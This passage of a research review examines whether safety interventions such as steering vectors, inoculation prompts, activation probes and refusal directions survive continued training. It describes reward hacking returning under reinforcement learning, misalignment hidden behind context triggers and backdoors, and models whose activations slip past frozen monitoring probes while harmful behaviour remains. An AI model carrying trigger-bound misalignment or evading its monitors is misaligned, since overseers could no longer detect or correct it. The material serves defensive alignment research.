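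DPO had the largest effect. On data similar to its training data, the share of conflicts in which the model followed the prompt rose from 58% to 93% in the first 160 of 800 steps and ended at 96%. The direction's cosine similarity to its original orientation stayed at 0.968 or higher throughout the run. Gupta and Gupta also disabled the model's 336 attention heads, which move information between tokens, one at a time. In each trained model they tested, at least seven of the eight most important heads were the same as before training. The model used none of those eight for a task that required recalling facts from memory.

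Steering confirmed that the original direction mattered. Subtracting it from the DPO model cut the rate of following the prompt to 43%, compared with 70% for a random vector of the same length, though the model also gave more answers that favoured neither source. Adding it to the model before DPO produced 35% of DPO's gain without notable side effects. The other 65% could come from using the same machinery in a way that adding a constant vector cannot reproduce, or from new computation. Gupta and Gupta say that the stability of one direction and one set of heads does not rule out new computation elsewhere. They use "pre-existing" to mean present in the instruction-tuned model they started from, which had already had some post-training.

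The GRPO runs barely changed how often the model followed the prompt. In the basic version, that rate rose by less than one percentage point on average, while the score for answering ordinary questions rose from 0.44 to 0.56. This supports the persistence view, because training improved the rewarded behaviour but had little effect on a related one.

### When training can get around an intervention

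Even where training opposes an intervention, reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding models for producing a film quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that initially produced the quotation 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%. One that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that never produced the quotation didn't learn it.

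The model initially solved one competition maths problem 3.9% of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward raised the rate to 10.2%, while training with partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Reinforcement learning can therefore do more than select behaviour that is already common, provided the reward gives credit for intermediate steps.

Training can also undo steering against reward hacking without changing the model's concept of hacking. If a steered model still hacks 3% of the time and hacks earn more reward than legitimate solutions, training can make hacking common again. If the model never hacks, an all-or-nothing reward has no hacks to reinforce, but partial credit for near-hacks might still bring hacking back.

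Clay and colleagues also report a result that counts against the strict form of the persistence view. They gave random rewards to a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model on 10,000 varied prompts. Random rewards favour no particular behaviour, so they did not train against instruction-following. Yet at around step 400 the model's scores collapsed on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. When they used only 100 maths prompts, the mathematics score fell from 86% to about 32%, but the instruction-following score fell only from about 79% to 77%. Noise alone can evidently destroy abilities if it is spread across enough kinds of prompt. Real rewards are much more informative, so the result is a reason for caution about very noisy training, not a prediction about ordinary runs.

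### Strength, side effects and scale

A concept can keep its direction while its influence changes greatly. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares how strongly personas affect models before and after training. The average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its original size, depending on the pair of models, though the effects generally kept their direction. The changes also varied by attribute. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of a persona's gender in all three tasks. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) also closely links a model's sensitivity to persona prompts to how it was post-trained.

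This matters for preventative steering, where a developer normally sets the strength once. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled the steering vector to the size of each model's activations, so their results do not show that a vector of fixed length keeps its effect. If activations doubled in size during a run, the same vector would be half as strong relative to them. Turning up the strength to compensate is risky. When Du and colleagues doubled their best steering strength, accuracy fell from 33.3% to 0.8%, even ignoring the tags. The directions themselves may also rotate as the weights change, which is a separate problem.

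The runs were also far smaller than the reinforcement learning that leading laboratories do. Du and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model for their main experiments, and Gupta and Gupta's GRPO runs lasted 200 steps. Moskvoretskii and colleagues covered a complete post-training process, but for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Marks and colleagues share this concern. They expect that massively scaling up post-training would make models less like their pretrained versions, and that it may become less accurate to describe post-training as mere elicitation. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they saw no sign that their theory was predicting behaviour less well, but this is only their impression. They also give no threshold at which post-training would have this effect, such as the point where reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining.

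A commenter on *the persona selection model* cited the scenario *AI 2027*, in which training on long tasks comes to use more compute than pretraining and gradually changes what "honest" means to the model, so that honesty interferes less with the tasks. The two views make similar predictions here. Training does change the concept, but because the original meaning reduces reward.

### Why a lasting concept does not guarantee a lasting intervention

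An intervention can lose its effect while the concept stays intact, because the model now does by default what the intervention used to make it do. Du and colleagues give an example with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes some worked examples. Before reinforcement learning, the examples raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 39.6% to 74.8%. Afterwards, the model scored 76.0% without them and 73.2% with them. The model need not have lost any understanding of the examples, since training had supplied most of what they used to add.

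A model can also contain a concept that does not control the behaviour the developer cares about. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned a persona's values from the start of pretraining. By the end of pretraining, they scored 52.1% on a test of those values, barely above the 49.3% that ordinary models scored, and most of the difference appeared only after post-training. Du and colleagues found a set of features that their trained model needed for arithmetic, but activating those features in the original model recovered only 6 of about 34 percentage points. Conversely, Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning reversed the effects of steering edits that were still in the weights, so a behaviour can return by another route.

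For inoculation prompts, even the persona selection model allows protection to fade in a long run. In the earlier example, the prompt worked perfectly because a malicious character and an ordinary one were equally likely to write the requested insecure code. Suppose instead that the probabilities are 50% and 45%, perhaps because the code is slightly worse than the prompt asked for. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by $0.50/0.45 \approx 1.11$. If the odds start at 1 to 99, then after $n$ independent examples they are

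$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.11^{\,n}$$

The chance of malice rises from about 3% after 10 examples to about 66% after 50, even though the meaning of the prompt and the nature of both characters stay the same. Real training is less extreme, because its examples overlap and its updates shrink as the model fits them better. But a prompt that explains nearly everything about the training answers could still protect a model well in a short run and poorly in a long one.

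## The view that the effect was a switch tied to the training context

A third view, unlike the first two, is that some of a prompt's protection never depended on its meaning. On this view, the model fully learns the bad behaviour but ties it to features of the training context, such as a system prompt that appeared in every example. Researchers call this *conditionalization*. The model behaves well when a developer tests it without that prompt, but badly if a later test happens to resemble the training context. The developer could then conclude that the protection had decayed, even though the model hadn't changed between the two tests.

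A simplified calculation shows why any prompt can have this effect. Take a single layer that multiplies its input activations $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. One training step on $x$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, x^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. On a new input $x'$, the output therefore changes by

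$$\Delta W\, x' = -\eta\, g\,(x \cdot x')$$

The change is proportional to the overlap between the new input and the training input. Suppose the system prompt contributes 3 to this overlap and a similar user question contributes 1. The overlap is then 4 with the training prompt and 1 without it, so removing the prompt removes three-quarters of the effect, regardless of the prompt's content. Real networks have many layers and train for many steps, so the actual share could be very different.

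The two accounts of protection make different predictions:

| Test | If the prompt's meaning protects | If a switch protects |
|---|---|---|
| Train with one irrelevant prompt | Little or no protection | Protection, but wanted traits may disappear too |
| Train with many paraphrases of a fitting prompt | Protection remains | Protection weakens, because no wording is constant |
| Test with prompts that share words or form with the training prompt | The trait returns only if the prompt asks for it | The trait can return even if the prompt is harmless or says the opposite |

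### Irrelevant prompts

One sign of a switch is that inoculation can suppress traits the developer wants to keep. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes this drawback. Two of the researchers had earlier investigated it by varying the training prompt in seven supervised setups. Irrelevant prompts, such as the statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise, reduced at least one trait in five of the setups. In a sixth, where the answers were in capitalized Spanish, they made the traits spread more widely. Even changing from one ordinary system prompt in training to another in testing lowered emergent misalignment. Each condition had only one training run, so individual results are noisy.

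In one of these setups, irrelevant prompts suppressed traits more strongly as the training set grew, though the Spanish setup showed no clear trend. If more data does tie the switch more closely to the training context, this kind of protection would strengthen over a long training run, whereas under the overwriting view it would fade.

The best evidence that a prompt's meaning matters comes from Tan and colleagues. Besides the placebo and trigger-string controls described earlier, they tested a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in the training data. Half of the 12,000 examples contained the trigger and insecure code, and the other half contained neither. An inoculation prompt describing a model that turns evil when it sees an unusual token largely disabled the trigger, even if the prompt didn't name the token. "You are a malicious, evil assistant." was much less effective. If any constant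 text could act as the switch, both prompts should have worked. The formula of Bhalla and colleagues explains the difference, because the pressure to learn the bad answers stays the same if a prompt doesn't make them more likely.

Riché and colleagues provide further evidence that a prompt's meaning matters. They first train an inoculation adapter, a small set of extra weights, to show the unwanted trait. They then attach it, frozen, while the model trains on the main data, and remove it afterward. They compared adapters with prompts on three traits that a prompt could not reliably elicit: writing in an unfamiliar cipher, hate speech from a safety-trained model, and sycophancy in a base model. The adapters suppressed all three. Inoculation prompts were among the weakest methods, and the model learned the cipher despite them. If any constant text could act as a switch, the prompts should have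 suppressed the cipher too.

Neither account alone fits these results. Irrelevant text gave no protection in Tan and colleagues' experiments and almost none in Grant and colleagues', but it clearly gave some protection in some of the seven setups. Several researchers think both processes operate, and one has guessed that they contribute about equally when a model trains on insecure code.

### Paraphrases

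The experiments in the seven setups also replaced the single inoculation prompt with many paraphrases, often thousands. Wanted traits usually recovered, which suggests the constant wording had been confining them, but unwanted traits usually recovered too. In the three setups with emergent misalignment, rephrasing removed most or all of the protection.

This fits the switch account, but paraphrases can also be weaker requests. Tan and colleagues found that prompts mentioning malice almost completely prevented emergent misalignment, while prompts that only mentioned being evil were somewhat less effective. A set of thousands of paraphrases will include many weak ones. Varying the wording also does not always stop inoculation from working. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 64 paraphrases of an ordinary inoculation prompt still gave strong protection, perhaps because 64 is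 few enough for the model to learn what they have in common.

### Inside an inoculated model

In August 2026 one researcher tried to separate the two accounts by examining activations as well as answers. They fine-tuned several copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice and tested them on unrelated questions without a system prompt. The copy trained with no added prompt gave misaligned answers 37.4% of the time. Training under "You are a malicious, evil assistant." lowered this to 3.6%, about the same as the original model. The rate was 14.3% after training with irrelevant facts such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." and 16.7% after training with 2,500 paraphrases of the evil prompt.

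The researcher then measured how far each copy's activations lay along a direction for misalignment. With their training prompts restored, all three inoculated copies were about halfway between a copy trained on good medical advice and the fully misaligned one. Much of the misalignment therefore seemed to be present but switched off. The measure is crude, however, because the copy trained on good advice was already 61% of the way from the original model to the misaligned one, even though it behaved well.

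The medical answers showed the switch more clearly. On a 0-to-1 scale of resemblance to the bad advice, the copy trained under the evil prompt scored 0.05 without the prompt and 0.79 with it. The second score was slightly higher than the uninoculated copy's. By contrast, Tan and colleagues' inoculated GPT-4.1 still wrote insecure code without the prompt.

Restoring the evil prompt raised misaligned answers to 36.8% on a smaller set of unrelated questions, but this is weak evidence of hidden misalignment because the original model gave 39.7% under the same prompt. The mosquito sentence is better evidence, since it raised the rate to 22.6% in the copy trained with irrelevant facts, compared with 0.2% in the original model. The false statement that Iceland has many mosquitoes had just as strong an effect, as did factual sentences about the Sahara and pianos that the copy had never seen. An instruction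 to use complete sentences had no effect. An irrelevant training prompt may therefore be a worse choice than an evil one, since real system prompts often contain facts. However, these results come from a single model trained on a single dataset.

### Partial cues

A switch can form even if the developer adds no instruction. In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o was trained on recipes. One in five was a fish recipe with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

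The same thing happened when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time by default, but 25% of the time when they used a system prompt to request the answer as a Python string. The researchers explain this by dividing what a model learns into a general tendency and a tendency tied to context. Mixing in good data, or adding an inoculation prompt, may reduce the general tendency and leave much of the one tied to context.

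Inoculation produced some surprising triggers. After GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the evil prompt, telling it that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI" led to misaligned answers. The same sentence did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had seen a similar effect with "You write secure code".

Another experiment used 90 training answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, GPT-4.1 trained without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten runs when the model was tested without a system prompt. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also raised it, which is hard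 to explain if only the prompt's meaning matters. Results varied greatly between runs, and a different inoculation prompt left a switch that only very similar prompts could trigger.

The switch was weaker when the training answers were closer to what the model would write itself. GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers under a prompt that requested them. When the answers came from GPT-4.1, restoring the prompt produced misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when they came from another model. With GPT-4.1's own answers, prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer had any effect. Qwen3-32B showed no such improvement.

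Similarity of activations is a better guide than similarity of wording to which prompts will act as triggers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied two inoculated Qwen models. For each test prompt, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations at the last token before the answer and the average activations on the training prompts. For emergent misalignment, this similarity had a rank correlation with the trait's return of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity of text. For the capital-letters trait, the correlations were about 0.9 in both models for activations and slightly negative for text.

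The overlap calculation would predict this result, but the evidence is only correlational. Activations just before an answer may already reflect what the model is about to write, especially in the late layers that Kwon and colleagues used for capital letters. Two prompts could then have similar activations because the model is about to answer both in capitals, whatever the reason. If similar activations do cause the trait to return, later training could turn a harmless prompt into a trigger by moving its activations closer to those of the training context, though nobody has tested this.

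A switch can also look like decay if the test prompts change. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of ordinary prompts and 30% of prompts that resemble its training data. In an early test with only ordinary prompts, the rate is 1%. If a fifth of the prompts in a later test resemble the training data, the rate is $0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 6.8\%$. To show that protection has faded, researchers need to give the same prompts to checkpoints from different stages of the run, and to include prompts that resemble the training context.

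Developers can better confine an unwanted trait to prompts that request it by also training the model on clean examples without that request. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of training examples known to be free of the trait and paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for it. They repeated these examples to fill a quarter of training and gave the rest the usual inoculation prompt. In all six setups, when prompts did not request the trait, the resulting models showed it less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less.

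The clean examples address the weakness described earlier, that ordinary inoculation data cannot favour "hack when asked" over "always hack", by raising the loss of a model that always hacks. They should therefore also help in a long training run, although Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not test durability. The examples must really be clean, since including bad answers by mistake greatly increased the unwanted trait.

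Inoculation adapters do not use a fixed training prompt. Riché and colleagues found that the basic version left fewer and much weaker triggers than inoculation prompts did. These triggers included prompts that negated the training prompt or shared its keywords. Versions that kept more of the wanted trait left more triggers than the basic version.

### A new word with a taught meaning

Ordinary inoculation prompts use words that also appear in everyday prompts, so accidental triggers are likely. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tests a possible solution, which is to add a new token to the model's vocabulary. The token means nothing at first, so the model has to learn its meaning in midtraining, before post-training. Users would never type the token by accident, and a developer can block the model from producing it.

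The main model was the 120-billion-parameter base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. It first trained on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with an equal amount of its original pretraining data. The documents described AI systems that behaved well except in a special mode, named by the token, in which they gave dangerous advice, went rogue or helped malicious users. The model then learned to chat from 200,000 conversations that never mentioned the token. Finally, it trained on about 18,000 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. Some versions of this data also had a harmless style, such as German or Shakespearean English, to check that wanted traits would carry over.

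Without the token, this model gave risky advice at the lower rate mentioned earlier, 0.21 against 0.49 for the baseline. Its average rate across six other misalignment tests was 0.17, against 0.41 for the baseline. The harmless styles carried over well. With the token restored, misalignment rose to about the level of a baseline model given the same system prompt, while the styles became only slightly more common. The token was therefore a selective switch, whereas a purely arbitrary one would have affected both similarly.

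The token's meaning and conditionalization both seem to have contributed to the effect. Tokens with harmless meanings protected less well. But when the token was back in the prompt, models that had learned a harmless meaning for it became about as misaligned as the others. The later training on risky advice had apparently tied the behaviour to the token regardless of its earlier meaning.

The switch also responded to ordinary words. The researchers tested the prompt "You are an AI assistant in X mode.", with three different words in place of X:

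| Test prompt | Risky advice | Other misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No mode | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox mode | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Simulation mode | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Quarantine mode | 0.51 | 0.37 |

None of these prompts had an effect before the training on risky advice. "Quarantine" is the closest in meaning to the token and had the strongest effect, even though the researchers had kept the English word out of the midtraining documents. The model may have responded to that meaning, or to the phrase "in … mode", which also appeared in training. All three words suggested an isolated or artificial setting, so a test with an unrelated mode would help to distinguish these explanations.

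Ordinary inoculation did better overall, and some of the styles carried over better with it. The new method did not work reliably at other sizes of the same model family. It had no consistent effect at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, it reduced misalignment on the other tests but not the risky advice, and tokens with harmless meanings worked about as well as tokens with unsafe ones. The researchers had tuned the method only on the 120-billion-parameter model, so these failures may reflect the settings more than the model size.

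The study also includes reinforcement learning runs of 2,000 steps, which is long for a test of inoculation. A judge model rewarded dangerous advice, and the model being trained answered without reasoning first. Without intervention, misalignment rose almost to the maximum. With a token taught from documents covering all three kinds of unsafe behaviour, misalignment stayed close to zero in every run when the model was tested without the token. Ordinary inoculation failed in at least one run. Tokens with harmless meanings gave no reliable protection, so meaning mattered more here than in the supervised experiments.

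This is encouraging evidence for durability within a run, but the result was fragile. A second model, taught from a fresh sample of the same type and amount of documents, was far less protected. Runs also began to learn the rewarded behaviour at very different times, sometimes several hundred steps apart, so a low rate of that behaviour at the end of training can mean either that the protection held or that the model had not yet learned much.

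In another set of runs, the model earned reward both for dangerous advice and for following formatting instructions. Here, ordinary inoculation worked better than the token. In the models trained with the token, the formatting instructions had become a second switch, and adding them to the test questions noticeably raised misalignment. Adding them hardly raised misalignment in the model trained with ordinary inoculation. The researchers suggest that an ordinary inoculation prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour within the context, so less of that behaviour becomes associated with other features of the prompt.

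They also tested the models from the first set of runs with a prompt saying that the assistant was *not* in the special mode. In one of three runs, the model was still misaligned on both sets of test questions. In another, it still gave risky advice but was otherwise less misaligned. In the third, misalignment fell on both sets, but not to zero. After reinforcement learning, the presence of the token mattered more than the meaning of the sentence containing it.

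## Do internal directions keep their meaning as the weights change?

*Representation drift*, a change during training in how a model's activations encode a concept, can ruin a steering direction or a probe but leave a prompt effective. The developer computes the direction or probe on an earlier version of the model, and it doesn't change as training continues. The model processes a prompt with its current weights, so if training changes how the model encodes malice, a request for malice may produce the new encoding.

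Directions can survive a lot of training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered finished assistants with persona directions extracted early in pretraining. More detailed evidence on drift comes from probes and from the direction that makes chat models refuse harmful requests.

### Three ways a direction can stop working

Let $\Delta_t$ be the usual difference in average activations between texts that show a concept and texts that do not, after $t$ training steps. Its direction is the concept's current direction, and its length measures how strongly the texts activate the concept. If $u_0$ is the original direction, scaled to length 1, then a frozen copy of it picks up the signal

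$$u_0 \cdot \Delta_t = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert \cos\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the original direction and the current one.

The direction that represents a concept can rotate during training. After a rotation of 60 degrees, a direction fitted earlier and then frozen captures half the signal, because $\cos 60° = 0.5$, while a direction refitted to the current model captures all of it. Steering with a frozen vector of length 1 likewise pushes the activations only 0.5 along the current direction, and also pushes them 0.87 perpendicular to it. Doubling the vector's length restores the full push along the current direction but raises the perpendicular push to 1.73, which may change something else.

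Inputs can also stop activating the concept, so that $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert$ shrinks while the angle stays at zero. If $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert$ halves, the frozen direction again picks up half the original signal, but refitting doesn't help because it returns the same direction. Adding the vector may still work, since it supplies the signal that the inputs no longer provide.

Finally, the concept can move to another layer. If $E_t(\ell)$ is the effect on behaviour of a direction fitted and added at layer $\ell$, the best layer is

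$$\ell^*_t = \arg\max_\ell E_t(\ell)$$

If $\ell^*_t$ falls from 14 to 12, a vector added at layer 14 may arrive after the model has already used the concept.

### Frozen probes after an update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often frozen probes fail when a model is updated. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four concepts: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether a request that sounds dangerous really is. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways. With six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons. Duan measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

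When the weights were stored at lower precision, only 1.9% of probes lost 0.05 or more in AUC. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which learns small additions to otherwise fixed weights, 43% of probes lost that much and 14% fell below an AUC of 0.70, the point at which Duan considers a probe unusable.

In most cases the updated activations still separated the two classes. New probes that Duan trained on them in 42 of the comparisons recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired the frozen probes without using labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and giving the probes the mapped activations. In a smaller set of tests, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, since recovering half the loss counted as a repair, but the probe for personal information returned to an AUC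 of 0.85 to 0.86, about where it had started. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse.

Which probes lost accuracy depended only partly on the subject of the training. The harmfulness probe lost accuracy mainly after safety training and hardly changed after training on removing private details. This fits the persistence view, which holds that training affects the concepts it acts on. But the probe for personal information lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC in all three updates in the smaller set, including those unrelated to privacy. The probe for requests that only sound dangerous was the most stable of the four, even after safety training.

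### Rotation with little loss of accuracy

A probe can keep working after the direction it detects has rotated substantially. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the changes in AUC ranged only from −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts from other sources, they ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

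A short derivation shows why the loss can be so small. Suppose a probe's scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d'$ widths apart. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes form round clouds and the concept rotates by $\theta$, the frozen probe keeps a separation of $d'\cos\theta$. For $d' = 2$, a refitted probe has an AUC of 0.92. A frozen one has 0.89 after a rotation of 30 degrees and 0.76 after 60. At 30 degrees the probe has lost 13% of the separation, but AUC hardly registers it.

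In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available to a refitted probe, slightly more than the 82% to 86% this rule predicts. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores. The chat versions showed no such consistent advantage, and Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory.

Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these from properties such as whether a prompt began with "How". A 30-degree rotation in one concept's direction therefore does not by itself show that training targeted that concept, because every direction in the model may rotate that much.

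Probes can also lose some performance while their AUC stays stable. The successors separated the classes slightly better than their base models did, so refitting the probes would still have raised AUC by 0.006 to 0.033 on the original prompts. Cutoffs were less reliable than rankings. At their default cutoff, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. AUC does not reflect this increase because it depends only on the order of the scores.

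Duan's much higher failure rate need not contradict these results. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, which pairs questions about killing a Python process with questions about killing a person. Duan's most stable probe used the same collection and had a large drop in only 8% of comparisons. Tsatsos also chose the layers that best separated the classes, while Duan pooled results from six fixed depths.

The formula also helps explain why Duan's four concepts differed so much. The rate of large drops was 57% for personal information, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for requests that only sound dangerous. The lower a concept's starting AUC, the higher this rate was, with starting AUC ranging from 0.85 for personal information to 0.99 for requests that only sound dangerous. If the probes for those two concepts each lost 30% of their separation, AUC would fall by 0.08 for personal information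 and by less than 0.04 for requests that only sound dangerous, so only the first would count as a large drop. Starting AUC doesn't explain the whole difference, because Duan's median losses, converted in the same way, were roughly 30% of the separation for personal information and about 10% for the other concepts.

Tsatsos also examined models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. These models came from one academic project, so the result may not hold for the much larger runs at leading laboratories.

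### Drift in the refusal direction

Researchers have tracked the refusal direction through training in more detail than most other directions. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 chat models for ten epochs on reasoning problems and everyday dialogue, and recomputed the direction during training. In all three models it drifted steadily away from the original, and it changed most sharply in the first epoch. They suggest that the high initial loss causes large updates, which get smaller as the model fits the data.

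To limit the drift, they added a term to the training loss. At layer $\ell$, let $r^{(\ell)}$ be the original refusal direction and $h^{(\ell)}_{j,t}$ the activation on token $j$ of a training answer at step $t$. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell, j} \left| r^{(\ell)} \cdot h^{(\ell)}_{j,t} - r^{(\ell)} \cdot h^{(\ell)}_{j,0} \right|$$

averaged over the training examples. The extra term penalises any change in how far each token's activation lies along the original direction, and leaves changes at right angles to it free.

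The penalty term reduced the drift, especially in deeper layers. In Llama 2, ordinary training raised the success rate of harmful requests and jailbreaks from 6% to 61%. A light penalty throughout training limited the rate to 29%, and a strong penalty during a few extra epochs at the start, followed by ordinary training, limited it to 20%. Reasoning accuracy was about 66% in every case. Qwen 2 showed similar gains, but in Llama 3 the light penalty lowered the rate only from 71% to 63%. A strong penalty throughout training made the models safer but reduced their gain in reasoning.

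An early penalty kept helping after its removal, which suggests that a disproportionate share of the damage happens at the start of a run. Du, Fan and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that drift causes the loss of refusal. But the penalty also restrains other changes in the model, and they report no run that penalised movement along a random direction instead.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, describe refusal with a small set of directions instead of one. If the columns of $B_0$ are the original directions and those of $B_t$ the refitted ones, each set at right angles to one another, the drift is

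$$D_t = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert B_0^\top B_t \rVert_*$$

where $k$ is the number of directions. The norm adds up the cosines of the angles between the two sets, so $D_t$ is 1 minus the average cosine. They also measured how strongly harmful prompts still activated the original directions, relative to the start. Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B are:

| Step | Drift, ordinary training | Activation, ordinary training | Drift, with penalty | Activation, with penalty |
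|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 400 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

A drift of 0.31 corresponds to a rotation of about 46 degrees if all the directions rotated equally. The directions were still drifting near the end, at about 0.02 per 100 steps, down from 0.07 in the first 100 steps.

Rotation of the directions could by itself explain the falling activation. An average cosine of 0.69 would reduce the signal along the original directions to about 0.69, close to the observed 0.68, and the other rows of the table match almost as well. This explanation is simpler than Asif and Amiri's interpretation that harmful prompts no longer activate refusal as strongly. Measuring the activation along the refitted directions would distinguish between the two.

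They also estimated how much of each training update fell within the original refusal directions. With ordinary training, this share rose from 0.12 to 0.46. A random update would score about 0.03, since there are four such directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The training therefore seems to act on refusal itself, as the persistence view requires. However, Asif and Amiri do not specify the training data alongside these figures, and their other experiments include both harmless tasks and harmful examples, which would likely push against refusal.

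Their penalty is the squared length of the part of each update that lies along the original directions. It cut the drift by about two-thirds and lowered a score for general usefulness only from 0.781 to 0.772. But they applied it to a method that leaves the model's own weights fixed and learns small edits to its activations, so the penalty may work less well when all the weights can change.

### Old and refitted directions compared

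Refitting does not always produce a better direction. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared Llama 2's original refusal direction with one refitted after medical fine-tuning. The best layer moved from 14 to 13. It moved from 14 to 12 after legal or financial training. In a Gemma 2 model, the best layer moved from 31 to 21 after medical training but stayed at 31 after financial training. They chose each layer using only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, so the smaller shifts could be noise.

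They then amplified each direction in the weights of a single layer. Without this change, an attack that adds optimised strings of text to harmful requests succeeded 31% of the time. Amplifying the original direction cut this to 4% at the new best layer, but only to 20% at the old layer. The refitted direction cut it only to 25% at the new layer. A stale direction can evidently still work well if the developer amplifies it at the right layer.

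However, age probably doesn't explain why the original direction worked better. The selection method had taken it from the last token of the prompt and the refitted direction from the fifth-last. Chhabra and colleagues found that at the last token, just before the answer begins, amplifying the original direction affected harmful prompts much more than harmless ones, while the refitted direction was barely selective. A direction refitted at the last token might have worked equally well.

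Their measurements also give the clearest example of inputs activating a concept less after fine-tuning. On harmful prompts, layer 13 of the fine-tuned model added about a quarter less to the activations along each direction. Changes to that layer's own weights caused almost none of this drop, so earlier layers must have passed on a weaker signal. Even a newly fitted direction separated harmful from harmless prompts less well than in the original model, so refitting could not have fully restored the separation.

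### Training against a probe

In the studies so far, training did not specifically reward the model for escaping the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which the probe supplies the training signal. The model writes answers, the probe scores their activations for harmfulness or dishonesty, and the loss falls as the activations move to the acceptable side of the probe's boundary. A KL penalty limits how far the model's other behaviour can change.

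The researchers tried three ways of handling the probe. The first was to freeze it. The second was to train it a little further after every model update, using the current model's activations on a fixed set of labelled answers. The third was to retrain it from scratch after every model update. The second and third methods can both follow a concept's direction as it rotates, but retraining from scratch may give a somewhat different boundary each time, and so a less steady signal.

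The main results compare training against frozen probes with training against continuously updated ones. With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the model's activations across the probes' boundary but left most of the behaviour in place. Continuously updated probes reduced the behaviour itself. In tests on Qwen3-14B, the honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. In the harmlessness tests, however, the models rarely refused outright, and some of their answers were garbled or misread the request, as when a question about making a bomb produced a recipe for a "bomb dish".

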